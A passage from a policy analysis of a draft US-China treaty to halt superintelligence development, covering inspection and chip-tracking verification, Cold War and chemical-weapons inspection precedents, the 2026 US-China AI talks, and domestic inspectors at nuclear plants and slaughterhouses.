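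Foreigners would have less physical access to military and intelligence data centres than to other sites, and more of the checks there would be automated. Neither government would be likely to sign without this concession. But it weakens verification at the sites where the other side would most suspect a hidden project, and the draft leaves the details for later.

The treaty focuses on training because, in August 2025, it wasn't clear that existing models could advance AI research much. The drafters write that once AI can substantially automate its own development, governments must also control how people use it, which would take more invasive measures than those in the treaty. AI may already have reached that point, since Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, though writing code is only part of research. Companies could keep running such models under the treaty, so inspectors would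 have to work out whether companies were using them to serve customers or to design better AI.

### Challenge inspections and breaches

Any party that suspected a hidden site could request a challenge inspection. Once the council called for one, the host country would have 24 hours to grant access. In the meantime, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Each country would have to accept up to 20 challenge inspections a year. Both the host and the requesting country would have to approve the inspectors.

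The main weakness is that the council must approve every challenge inspection by consensus, so the United States and China, as founding members, could each veto a visit to their own territory. The drafters modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but as Scher notes, that treaty gives the host no right to refuse. No state has yet used it to demand a challenge inspection. A workable version of the draft treaty would probably have to take away the suspected country's vote.

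A state accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, half the time the chemical weapons treaty allows. If the council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, make the state give up hardware, or call for sanctions. These decisions would also need consensus, so the two most important members could again block action against themselves.

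Under Article XII, a single state with credible evidence that someone was building superintelligence in breach of the treaty could take "Protective Actions" without the council's prior approval. It would normally have to try measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council first. As a last resort, it could sabotage the project, seize chips or bomb the data centre. It would have to publish its targets and the conditions under which it would stop, and the council would review the action afterwards. The other parties would promise in advance not to retaliate.

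Choussat and Khoja rely on much the same threat. The drafters defend writing it down because deterrence works better when everyone knows the consequences, and because explicit rules may limit abuse. But the attacker would judge the evidence itself, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States treating an air strike on its own data centre as measured enforcement. If the threat isn't believable, the treaty has little else to use against either country.

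A state could leave with 12 months' notice, but would first have to send its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment out of the country or destroy them. For the United States or China, this would mean dismantling most of its AI industry. The drafters acknowledge that North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and kept its weapons programme despite sanctions. They mention switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's clusters, but leave these switches out of the draft treaty.

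### Finding undeclared sites

Chip production is the easiest place to start. According to the draft, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines they require, and two or three companies dominate the specialised memory. Monitors would follow each new AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. China's growing domestic chip industry complicates this because it depends less on these suppliers.

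To account for chips sold before tracking began, governments would collect several years of sales records from chipmakers and server companies and compare them with what owners declared. Even a classified project probably bought its chips through a traceable company at some point. Foreign inspectors could check samples of the records without seeing every customer's purchases.

Smuggling leaves a large gap in the records. The drafters estimate that between 100,000 and one million H100s have reached China illegally. Even 100,000 would be enough for a hundred clusters of 1,000 chips, each able to complete a banned run in about a month. Officials would therefore have to investigate smuggling networks and repair shops as well as ordinary sales.

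Power use reveals the largest sites. One H100 draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home, so 100,000 of them need as much electricity as a city. Satellites can detect the substations, transmission lines and waste heat of sites with more than 10,000 chips. Inspectors could also visit other heavy users of electricity, such as aluminium smelters, to confirm what the power is used for. A cluster of 100 chips uses only as much power as 100 homes, and the drafters don't rely on satellites or electricity data to find clusters that small.

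Officials would need informants to detect small clusters. A data centre relies on technicians, cooling engineers and suppliers as well as researchers, and any of them might report it. The drafters rate whistleblowers as very useful to foreign verifiers for any cluster larger than a single chip, but expect interviews to be less useful. They would protect informants and their families, and void any contract that forbids informants to speak. Paying informants might bring in more reports, but governments could see it as bribing their citizens to betray them.

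These methods complement each other reasonably well for large sites, where a hidden project would have to stay out of sales records, avoid detection by satellite and keep its own staff from reporting it. They are much weaker against a few hundred chips in an ordinary building. The drafters say that chip tracking may not give enough assurance if a government deliberately undermines the search of its own territory.

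### Policing ideas and experiments

Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. It also covers methods for spreading training across many sites and work on better AI chips. Officials would ban some of this research and monitor the rest. Applied work in fields such as drug discovery and climate modelling would stay legal as long as it didn't advance general abilities.

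There are few enough people to watch that officials could interview them all every year, but it would be difficult to know whether their answers were true. The drafters estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred may be critical. If each interview took one official a full day, and each official did 200 a year, 25 officials could interview all 5,000 annually. Covering the roughly 70,000 people who attend the main AI conferences would take 350.

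In his later survey of ways to verify such a ban, Scher considers three kinds of violator: a secret state project, an established company and a rogue academic. To detect a secret state project, he relies mainly on intelligence and whistleblowers. He would like to pay informants as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The commission gives them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests international search warrants, sting operations and polygraphs, though scientists have not shown that polygraphs are reliable for screening.

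Companies that admit to working close to the banned research would face closer supervision. They could register their research plans in advance and submit results before publication. Five or more employees from different divisions might periodically sign a statement that nobody is doing banned research. These statements would be inexpensive and could expose employees who lie to penalties, but Scher expects them to fail against a highly competent adversary.

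He is more hopeful about automated checks. An AI system could read a company's code and experiment logs and report only possible violations to inspectors, which would keep most trade secrets private. Other software could flag users' requests for AI models to do forbidden research. Many AI companies already screen for other dangerous uses, so adding AI research should be fairly easy. Proving to a foreign government that the screening covers everything would be much harder.

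All these checks apply only to companies and chips that inspectors know about. They would miss the eight-chip clusters that Scher considers effectively undetectable. Running a model also takes relatively few chips, so inspectors would need to monitor nearly all the relevant clusters to be confident that no AI system was doing banned research.

Scher would therefore also try to prevent AI systems that can do research from being built or spreading. But nobody can currently establish the upper limit of what a model can do, so an inspector cannot certify that it is incapable of AI research. Companies' security is also unlikely to stop a well-resourced state from stealing a model's weights. Methods for confirming which data a company trained on need more work.

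The strongest argument for a research ban is that it might work without catching every violator. Most researchers obey the law, and investors avoid illegal projects. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. If effort fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, the threefold gain that now takes a year would take ten. The treaty's thresholds would then last for decades rather than a few years. Nobody knows whether progress would slow that much, especially if AI systems could replace the researchers who left.

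### Which checks are ready

Two surveys examine how governments could verify limits on AI without relying on trust. Scher and Thiergart cover how to locate chips, confirm that known chips aren't doing a large training run, and test another country's model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper mostly by researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, sorts verification methods into six "layers". Its team checked the findings with 18 experts in fields such as computer security, hardware and international relations, but the paper has not had formal peer review.

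Three of the six layers depend on equipment: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. The surveys largely agree on which methods governments could use soon.

| Method | *Verifying International Agreements on AI* | Scher and Thiergart |
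|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes | Ready to implement; effectiveness unclear | Likely to be effective, with strong precedent |
| Staff interviews | Simple and with precedent; effectiveness unclear | Likely to be effective, with strong precedent |
| Security features built into chips | Unsolved technical problems; insecure chips may need replacing | Need better protection against tampering |
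| Added devices that monitor chips | Can be fitted to existing chips after more research | One version could be designed and tested in under two years |
| Power and similar measurements | Unsolved problems; sensors still to make and install | Difficult to rely on against a state |
| Re-running declared work | Needs small computing sites that both sides can secure | Needs data centres that both sides trust, "a tall order" |

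Scher and Thiergart add physical visits to count chips, which governments could begin immediately. They are more optimistic about whistleblowers and interviews than the RAND team. The RAND team points out that whistleblowing depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are, and that interviews depend on whether those people can lie undetected. Neither survey reports a measured detection rate for any of these methods.

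The RAND team suggests that each complete layer could verify compliance by itself, so several together would provide redundancy. If each of the three human layers had an independent 50% chance of exposing a secret project, the project would escape all three one time in eight. But a small, loyal team would be hard to expose through any of them, so the real chance of escape would probably be higher.

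The technical layers could give stronger evidence, but not yet. Some AI chips have a feature called Confidential Computing, which lets two parties run an agreed test without revealing their data to each other. The UK AI Security Institute has tried it in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. The RAND team expects that skilled attackers could break existing versions, and lists the research still needed, from secure open-source chip designs to tests by teams hired to defeat the system.

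The survey's findings don't show that anyone could enforce limits as low as the treaty's 10^24 FLOP and 16 chips, because the RAND team looks only at work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months. At the speed assumed earlier, 2,000 chips running for 60 days would perform about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times the level at which the treaty bans training. The team also doubts that the three human layers, which are the most readily available, would reliably catch small-scale use of powerful models, because so few people would need to know about it.

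The two groups also disagree about how long a limit could last. The RAND team thinks governments probably cannot keep AI below any fixed level of ability forever, because chips and algorithms keep improving. It suggests using verification to watch the most advanced systems, so that countries can understand new abilities and use them for defence before they spread. Limits on chipmaking, and perhaps on large experiments, could slow progress and gain more time, but the team mentions them only as an option with serious drawbacks. The treaty's drafters doubt that defences would be enough against superintelligence, so they would accept those drawbacks from the start.

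Until the technology is ready, the treaty would require owners to switch off any group of chips if the technical body could not be sure what it was doing, and inspectors would check that the chips stayed off. The drafters think that secure monitoring features for new chips need another two to five years of development, and that fitting them to existing chips might take one or two years if governments had already located the chips. Governments could start a halt sooner, but they would have to keep inspectors permanently at the data centres that stayed open and shut down any they could not verify.

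## Arms inspections between rival states, and where the US and China stand

A mutual halt needs two rivals to let in each other's inspectors. Washington and Moscow did this with nuclear missiles, and some supporters of AI inspection argue that rivals who could count warheads can also check AI companies. The strength of this comparison depends on what the inspectors counted and what happened when a government shut them out. The table covers the missile treaties, International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspections in Iraq, the Chemical Weapons Convention, and a protocol that would have given the Biological Weapons Convention its own inspectors.

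| Regime | What inspectors checked | Time to agree the rules | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty (1987) | Medium-range missiles and their launchers | 6 years, including a 16-month break | Up to 185 short-notice visits by each side over 13 years, plus resident teams |
| New START (2010) | Long-range missiles and bombers, and the warheads on them | About 1 year; its predecessor, START I, took 9 | 328 inspections |
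| IAEA in Iraq, before 1991 | Nuclear material that Iraq declared | Under 1 year for the standard agreement | About two visits a year |
| IAEA in Iraq, 2002–03 | Any site | None: the UN Security Council imposed them | 218 inspections at 141 sites in about three months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Declared stockpiles and chemical plants | 12 years | 241 industry inspections a year before the pandemic |
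| Biological weapons protocol (2001) | Nothing, because it never took effect | 6½ years of talks | None |

### Missiles and warheads

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 of them by June 1991. Inspectors checked the initial missile inventories, watched crews burn, crush or blow up the missiles, and returned at short notice to check that closed bases had not reopened.

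The treaty also created the closest precedent for a resident inspector at an AI company. Up to 30 Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and a Soviet team of the same size lived near a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah, owned by a private company, Hercules. Both teams stayed for nearly 13 years, but their job was to monitor the gates. They could examine a departing vehicle only if it was big enough to carry a banned missile, and they had no right to read designs or question engineers. A rival state has thus kept inspectors outside an American company's plant without learning much about the work inside.

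In March 1990, during a dispute over an X-ray scanner, Soviet officials sent missiles out of the Votkinsk gate without letting the Americans scan them. The US government protested, the two governments negotiated rules for using the scanner, and the treaty stayed in force.

The START treaties on long-range weapons introduced partial counting of warheads. Under New START, the host told visiting inspectors how many warheads each missile at a base carried. The inspectors picked one missile, the host put a cover over its front end, and the inspectors counted the objects under the cover. They never saw a warhead's design. No US treaty with Russia or the Soviet Union has provided for counting warheads in storage.

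The inspections worked until one side wanted them to stop. Both governments paused them in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, during the war in Ukraine, Russia barred American inspectors from its sites, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation in New START. The United States withheld data and revoked Russian inspectors' visas in return, but it couldn't make Russia let inspectors back in. The treaty expired in February 2026. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that when Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in November, they agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks.

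Early in 1987 the United States proposed inspections of any suspect site at any time. It dropped the idea once the Soviet Union seemed willing to agree, largely because American intelligence agencies and defence contractors didn't want Soviet inspectors visiting their sites.

### Iraq's declared and undeclared sites

Iraq had promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons. The IAEA checked this by accounting for the nuclear material that Iraq declared, most of it reactor fuel at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad. Inspectors measured the fuel in November 1990 and correctly found none missing. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on several ways to enrich uranium, including some in buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors did not visit.

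After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere. In June 1991 Iraqi guards turned them away from one base, and a few days later soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors photographed trucks removing calutrons, the large electromagnets Iraq was using to enrich uranium. Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme in July. In September its forces held 44 inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days because the team refused to hand back documents about the weapons programme. Each time, Iraq gave way under pressure from the Security Council, backed by the threat of more bombing.

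Supporters of AI inspection can fairly cite Iraq, where inspectors with full access uncovered a large secret programme within months. But the inspectors had that access because Iraq had just lost a war, and nobody can impose the same terms on China or the United States. The IAEA's normal powers changed more slowly. In 1997 its board approved a stronger model agreement that gives inspectors some access to undeclared places, and each country can decide whether to sign it.

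Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The United States invaded within two weeks, and American investigators who then searched the country reached the same conclusion as the inspectors. An AI pause could also break down even if the inspectors made no mistakes, because a government that already suspects its rival may not believe a report that finds no violations.

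China would also have at least one well-known precedent for fearing that AI inspectors would double as spies. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the missions of UNSCOM, the UN commission responsible for inspecting Iraq's non-nuclear weapons, to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications.

### Chemical plants and drug companies

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better comparison than missile inspections because most of the places AI inspectors would visit, unlike missile bases, don't belong to governments. The convention has governed private industry since 1997. Its inspectors check that a plant's equipment and records match what its government declared and that the plant isn't making banned chemicals. Around 5,000 plants are open to inspection, so at 241 visits a year the average plant would be inspected about once every 20 years. AI inspectors would have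 far fewer companies to cover but would need to visit much more often.

Companies accepted these visits partly because they had helped design them. American chemical manufacturers supported the treaty, and several governments held trial inspections at working plants before it was final. The treaty also includes "managed access", which lets a host protect secrets during a challenge inspection by removing papers, covering equipment and logging off computers. An inspector looking for nerve agent can still take a sample from a pipe under these conditions, but an AI inspector would have almost nothing left to inspect once the computers were logged off.

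There is no record yet of a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so nobody knows how a powerful country would respond to one. The convention's executive council can cancel a request only if three quarters of its members vote to do so. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* requires consensus, but the convention's rule would suit it better. American law weakens the convention, however. The 1998 act that implements it lets the president refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories abroad.

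Inspections for biological weapons went worse. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly breached it with a huge weapons programme, much of it run inside an organisation that posed as a civilian drug business. In 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia agreed to visit each other's biological sites. Western teams went to Russian institutes, and Russian teams went to American sites, including plants owned by the drug company Pfizer. These visits are the closest anyone has come to reciprocal inspection of a fast-moving, commercially valuable technology, but they stopped in the mid-1990s, mainly because Russia would not open its military laboratories.

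Negotiators then spent six and a half years on a protocol with declarations, routine visits and investigations of suspected breaches. On 25 July 2001 the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, rejected it. He said the draft "would put national security and confidential business information at risk" and would not catch cheats. American drug companies had lobbied against intrusive visits. Both complaints had some merit, because a small laboratory can make a dangerous pathogen with ordinary equipment and clean up before anyone arrives. More than twenty years later the convention still had no inspectorate.

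### Which features carry over to AI

The supply of chips is the best reason to think AI would be easier to control than nuclear technology. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) found that each item on the list of nuclear goods that exporting countries control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. He thought international rules could focus on the five to ten biggest AI companies. If computing budgets kept growing, the largest training run of 2030 would need about 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people.

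Missile inspections are a useful model for buildings and hardware like these. Inspectors could count the chips in a hall and watch the gate, as missile inspectors did at Votkinsk, while learning little about the company's research. Belfield describes a digital version, in which an auditor sends puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't respond in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns nothing about the computation, much as inspectors who counted covered warheads learned nothing about their design. But chips in a commercial data centre are supposed to be busy, so a missed response is little evidence of undeclared training unless the auditor also has a reliable record of the permitted work.

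Belfield warns that his case would be much weaker if better algorithms or distributed training reduced the need for giant data centres. This is a realistic concern because algorithms have kept improving.

Software is harder to control than anything in the four episodes. When a crew crushed a missile in front of witnesses, both sides could subtract one from the total, but deleting a model in front of an inspector shows only that one copy is gone. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Inspectors couldn't count the copies, though a treaty could try to limit how many chips run the model.

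AI work is also more dual-use than missiles were. The Soviet SS-20 had no civilian use, so an inspector who found one at a closed base knew what it was for. Chemicals were more difficult, so negotiators listed the dangerous ones and set the quantities that companies had to declare. Thresholds on training compute are an attempt at a similar list for AI. They work for big training runs, but an inspector can't test an experiment the way they would a chemical sample to find out whether it is safety research.

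Treaty rules also change slowly. The chemical treaty took effect in 1997, but its members did not amend its list of banned substances until 2019, more than a year after an attack in England with an unlisted nerve agent. AI developers may triple the efficiency of their algorithms in a year. An AI inspectorate would need the power to change its own thresholds quickly, which governments have rarely given to an international body.

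Private ownership looks like less of an obstacle. Hercules and thousands of chemical companies have put up with foreign inspectors, who mostly saw gates, pipes and production records. But inspecting a whole AI lab would give inspectors access to the messages and code that contain its trade secrets. In that respect AI labs are more like Pfizer and its competitors than Hercules, and the drug industry helped to defeat the proposed inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention.

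The warhead argument supports counting chips and checking known data centres, but gives little support for reading a rival's research. Negotiating time is less of a problem than START I suggests. Washington and Moscow needed nine years for that treaty but only about one for New START, because they could reuse most of the old rules. A first AI agreement would have no such template, so trial inspections before any deal could save years.

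### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September 2026 the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and the US treasury secretary Scott Bessent held the two governments' first AI dialogue, during trade talks in New York. China's commerce ministry described it as part of the existing trade negotiations, the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 reported in *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Running the talks through trade officials gives them a regular schedule and access to both leaders, and also ties AI safety to tariffs and chip sales.

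Xi then visited Washington, and both governments published their accounts of the summit on 25 and 26 September. China's foreign ministry said the leaders had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with the next exchange in November. The White House account was similar, but it called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and said both leaders had agreed to use it (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). It also promised a meeting of the new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese ministry didn't confirm that Xi had adopted the term, saying only that China "respects the US side's wording" (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*).

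Neither account mentioned limits on AI development or any means of checking them. An incident channel lets one government warn another, and it relies on each to report honestly. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA, in *US, China plan AI incident channel*, that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. Both would also need technical staff to run the channel. He thought one likely trigger was an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. A government that can't require its own companies to report a break-in is far from able to show a rival that they have stopped training.

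The preparations for November added little. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to compare good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping humans in command. Sharing a testing method could eventually help with verification, but it doesn't let either side test the other's models. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the dialogue would also cover the alert channel. Also on 10 November, the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said that officials had held technical conversations about safeguards but had nothing to announce, according to Prokerala's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026).

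Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the official Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (edited by Xiong for Guangming Online, 2026), Xi called for more coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control. In the same account, Trump named super intelligence, along with farm products and energy, as an area for cooperation. The account does not mention inspections.

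The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". This was a real change for a president who had argued that regulation would help China win, but KJZZ noted that nobody had said what the guardrails would be, when negotiators would write them or how they would apply. Bessent also announced an understanding that humans must take part in major military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included this understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. It would be very hard to verify, since an inspector would have to know how a military command makes decisions in a war.

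The leaders therefore discussed AI in November. The governments had also set a separate formal dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, but it remains unclear whether they held it. No published description of its agenda included verification.

The United States and the Soviet Union opened their crisis hotline in 1963 and first inspected each other's missile sites in 1988. AI talks could move faster, but the hotline didn't lead to inspections by itself. Inspections became possible after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power and decided that openness served Soviet interests.

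### Would China let inspectors in?

Chinese officials keep asking for more cooperation. On 13 November, Foreign Minister Wang Yi called for more dialogue on science and AI in a meeting with American political and business representatives, according to *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026), a report by Vietnam's state broadcaster, VOV. Xi has raised human control of AI with Trump in person. China also has experience with inspections, since international inspectors have visited its chemical plants under the chemical weapons treaty for more than 25 years.

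China would have something to gain, too. American labs are ahead, so Chinese inspectors in San Francisco would probably learn more than American inspectors in Hangzhou. A mutual halt would also stop the United States from using automated research to increase its lead. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind". If Chinese leaders privately agree, they may prefer a freeze to a race they expect to lose.

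The United States could also offer China access to advanced chips. Belfield proposes that only countries with certified AI regulation should be able to import the most advanced ones. This would give China a commercial reason to accept checks, whereas the Soviet Union got nothing comparable for opening its missile bases.

That offer seems to be losing value. Nvidia's H200 is the best chip that China can buy under licence, but Bessent said on 20 November that Chinese orders for it had been few because China was building its own supply. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies renting advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* said Beijing was ready to answer further restrictions with its own. If China expects to lose access to American chips whatever it does, it has little reason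 to open its labs in exchange for them.

The evidence that China would not consent is stronger. China has never allowed another country to inspect its nuclear forces, and in July 2024 it suspended arms control talks with Washington over American weapons sales to Taiwan. Xi raised Taiwan again in Shenzhen, warning Trump to avoid major setbacks in relations. Russia ended nuclear inspections during a dispute about Ukraine, and China could likewise end AI inspections during a dispute about Taiwan, even if neither side had broken the AI agreement.

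Beijing's idea of AI governance also differs from mutual policing. On 16 November a reporter asked the foreign ministry about an AI declaration that the United States and nine other countries had reportedly signed. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, called AI the common wealth of humanity and objected to closed, exclusive groups, according to 第一财经, *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026), a Chinese business news report. Wang objected to treating technology as a security matter. A system run by the United States and China alone, with inspectors looking for dangerous research, would conflict with both positions. Chinese diplomats could drop these objections if the terms were good, as Soviet diplomats did in the 1980s, but they would want a larger role for the United Nations or other countries.

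Whether China would agree probably depends on whether its leaders expect the gap with the United States to grow or shrink. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He said the modest results of September might already be near the limit of what the relationship allows. Kyle Chan called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". In *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) likewise expected no sweeping agreement to slow AI, but saw an opening for cooperation on AI's worst dangers. All three are observers in the West, and Chinese leaders haven't said publicly what inspections they would accept.

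### Would the United States?

The United States has repeatedly resisted intrusive inspections, though debates about inspection usually treat China as the reluctant party. The US backed away from such inspections in 1987, gave its president a veto over them in 1998, and rejected the proposed inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001, each time to protect military or commercial secrets. American AI labs have more of both kinds of secrets than the drug companies did in 2001.

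The Trump administration has given similar reasons for caution. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent argues the American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Chan thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him freer to talk to Beijing. That confidence could also make him less willing to pause development, because the leading country loses more from a pause.

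US domestic politics could make an agreement with China easier or harder. Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, and the economist Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that this leaves Trump less room to deliver what he promises Xi. But some Democrats want to go further than Trump. Representative Yassamin Ansari, for example, has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development. A formal treaty would need two thirds of the Senate, so senators from both parties would have to accept Chinese inspectors in American companies.

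The two governments could more easily begin with a type of inspection both have accepted before, such as visits to count equipment at declared commercial sites. Inspectors might count the chips in a few large data centres without seeing the companies' code or messages. These visits would not verify a pause, but they would show whether each government lets inspectors back in when relations get worse, which has not yet been tested for AI.

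## Inspectors who can stop work in nuclear power, meat and banking

A government doesn't need a rival's consent to inspect its own companies. American officials already work inside nuclear plants, slaughterhouses and large banks, and the government can stop work at all three, mainly because these companies need its permission to operate. A reactor needs a licence, a bank needs a charter, and meat needs a federal mark before anyone can sell it. Federal law requires no comparable permission to start a training run.

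### Nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing inspectors at power plants in 1978, the year before the Three Mile Island accident. In December 2022 the NRC had about 150 of these resident inspectors, with at least two at each plant and some at fuel factories and construction sites. They visit control rooms, read operators' logs, watch repairs and hear safety complaints from staff. To keep them independent, the agency limits each posting to seven years and discourages inspectors from socialising with plant employees.

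Rules under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 entitle Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspectors to "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", according to FindLaw. When the NRC proposed the rules, one commenter objected that they allowed searches without a warrant, which the Constitution restricts. The NRC replied that companies consent to lawful inspections in advance when they take a licence. If a law required frontier AI developers to hold licences, the government could probably make the same argument. If labs were unlicensed, inspectors might need a lab's consent or a warrant.

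A resident inspector can't personally order a reactor shutdown. Inspectors report serious problems to the plant's operators and to NRC managers, and the managers decide whether to issue a notice of violation, a fine or a shutdown order. Reactor licences also require operators to shut the reactor down without waiting for an order if certain safety equipment stays broken for longer than a set time.

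The NRC very rarely orders a working reactor to close, but it can do so quickly. On 24 March 1987 it received information that operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania had been sleeping in the control room. A week later it gave the one running reactor 36 hours to shut down, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987). The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) explains that the agency acted because it no longer had "reasonable assurance" that the company would run the plant safely. It didn't have to prove that an accident was close. The plant stayed closed for about two years.

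The resident inspector programme was nine years old by then, but it took a tip to expose the sleeping operators. They worked the night shift and had been sleeping on duty for at least five months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed*. AI inspectors who worked only office hours would also miss what happens at night, when training runs continue.

Inspectors at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio saw signs of leaks and corrosion but didn't recognise their importance, according to GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress. By late 2001 NRC staff were worried enough to prepare an order closing the plant by 31 December. They then agreed with the owner that it could run until 16 February 2002, as the anti-nuclear group NIRS recounts in *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision*. In March workers found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving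 less than half an inch of metal to hold in the pressurised water.

The NRC had no guidance on when to shut a plant, so its staff used guidance written for licence changes. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* recommended that the NRC write guidance for shutdowns, but the NRC disagreed. An AI inspectorate would often face similar decisions about whether to stop work, because the evidence that a model or an experiment is dangerous will usually be incomplete.

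The NRC is reducing routine nuclear inspection. A typical site with two reactors required 2,012 inspection hours a year, according to the NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026). In March 2026 the commissioners approved changes that, with related ones, cut those hours by an estimated 38%, although the NRC (2026) will keep at least two resident inspectors at each plant. Its staff noted that yearly events that could have led to a serious accident had fallen by about 60% since 2000. AI has no comparable safety record, so a new inspectorate would have little evidence for deciding how many hours of inspection to require.

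### Slaughterhouses

Meat inspectors have more power, because slaughter may not go ahead without them. Under the Federal Meat Inspection Act of 1906, staff of the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) must examine animals before slaughter and carcasses afterwards. A 1957 law covers poultry. Inspectors may enter any part of a plant by day or night.

The US Department of Agriculture, which runs FSIS, counted 7,259 permanent field staff at the agency in September 2025, for 7,100 establishments. Inspectors need to be at slaughter lines throughout the shift, but can make shorter visits to plants that only process meat. In the 2025 fiscal year, the agency's staff inspected 160 million head of livestock and 9.9 billion birds.

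An inspector who finds a problem can immediately tag a machine, hold back meat, or slow or stop the line. For wider failures, FSIS can withhold the inspection mark or suspend inspection, which closes the affected part of the business. It usually sends a warning first and gives the company a few days to reply, but it can skip the warning if the danger is immediate. Withdrawing inspection permanently requires a formal legal process.

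Few meat inspection findings lead to a suspension. *USDA's meat inspections continue at brisk pace* (Food Safety News, 2025) reports that inspectors performed 3,906,198 checks in the first half of fiscal 2025 and recorded 46,999 breaches, or about 1.2%. Companies appealed 827 of them. FSIS began 75 administrative actions between October and December 2024, a count that includes both warnings and suspensions but excludes brief line stops. Over the whole year, the agency carried out 8.1 million food safety procedures and took more than 200 enforcement actions, or about one action for every 40,000 procedures.

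Even inspectors who can stop a production line may wait too long. Inspectors recorded 69 violations at a Boar's Head plant in Virginia in about a year, but FSIS suspended inspection there only in July 2024, during a listeria outbreak that killed ten people.

The rule does give meat companies a reason to want inspectors. When budget cuts threatened to furlough FSIS staff in 2013, thousands of plants faced closure, so the industry lobbied Congress, which provided the money. If a large training run couldn't start without an inspector's signature, labs would also want the inspectorate to be well staffed.

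They would also press it to sign quickly. Under one inspection system, pork plants may process at most 1,106 pigs an hour, about one every three seconds. In February 2026 FSIS proposed removing that limit while still inspecting every carcass (*Constituent Update*, 2026).

### Large banks

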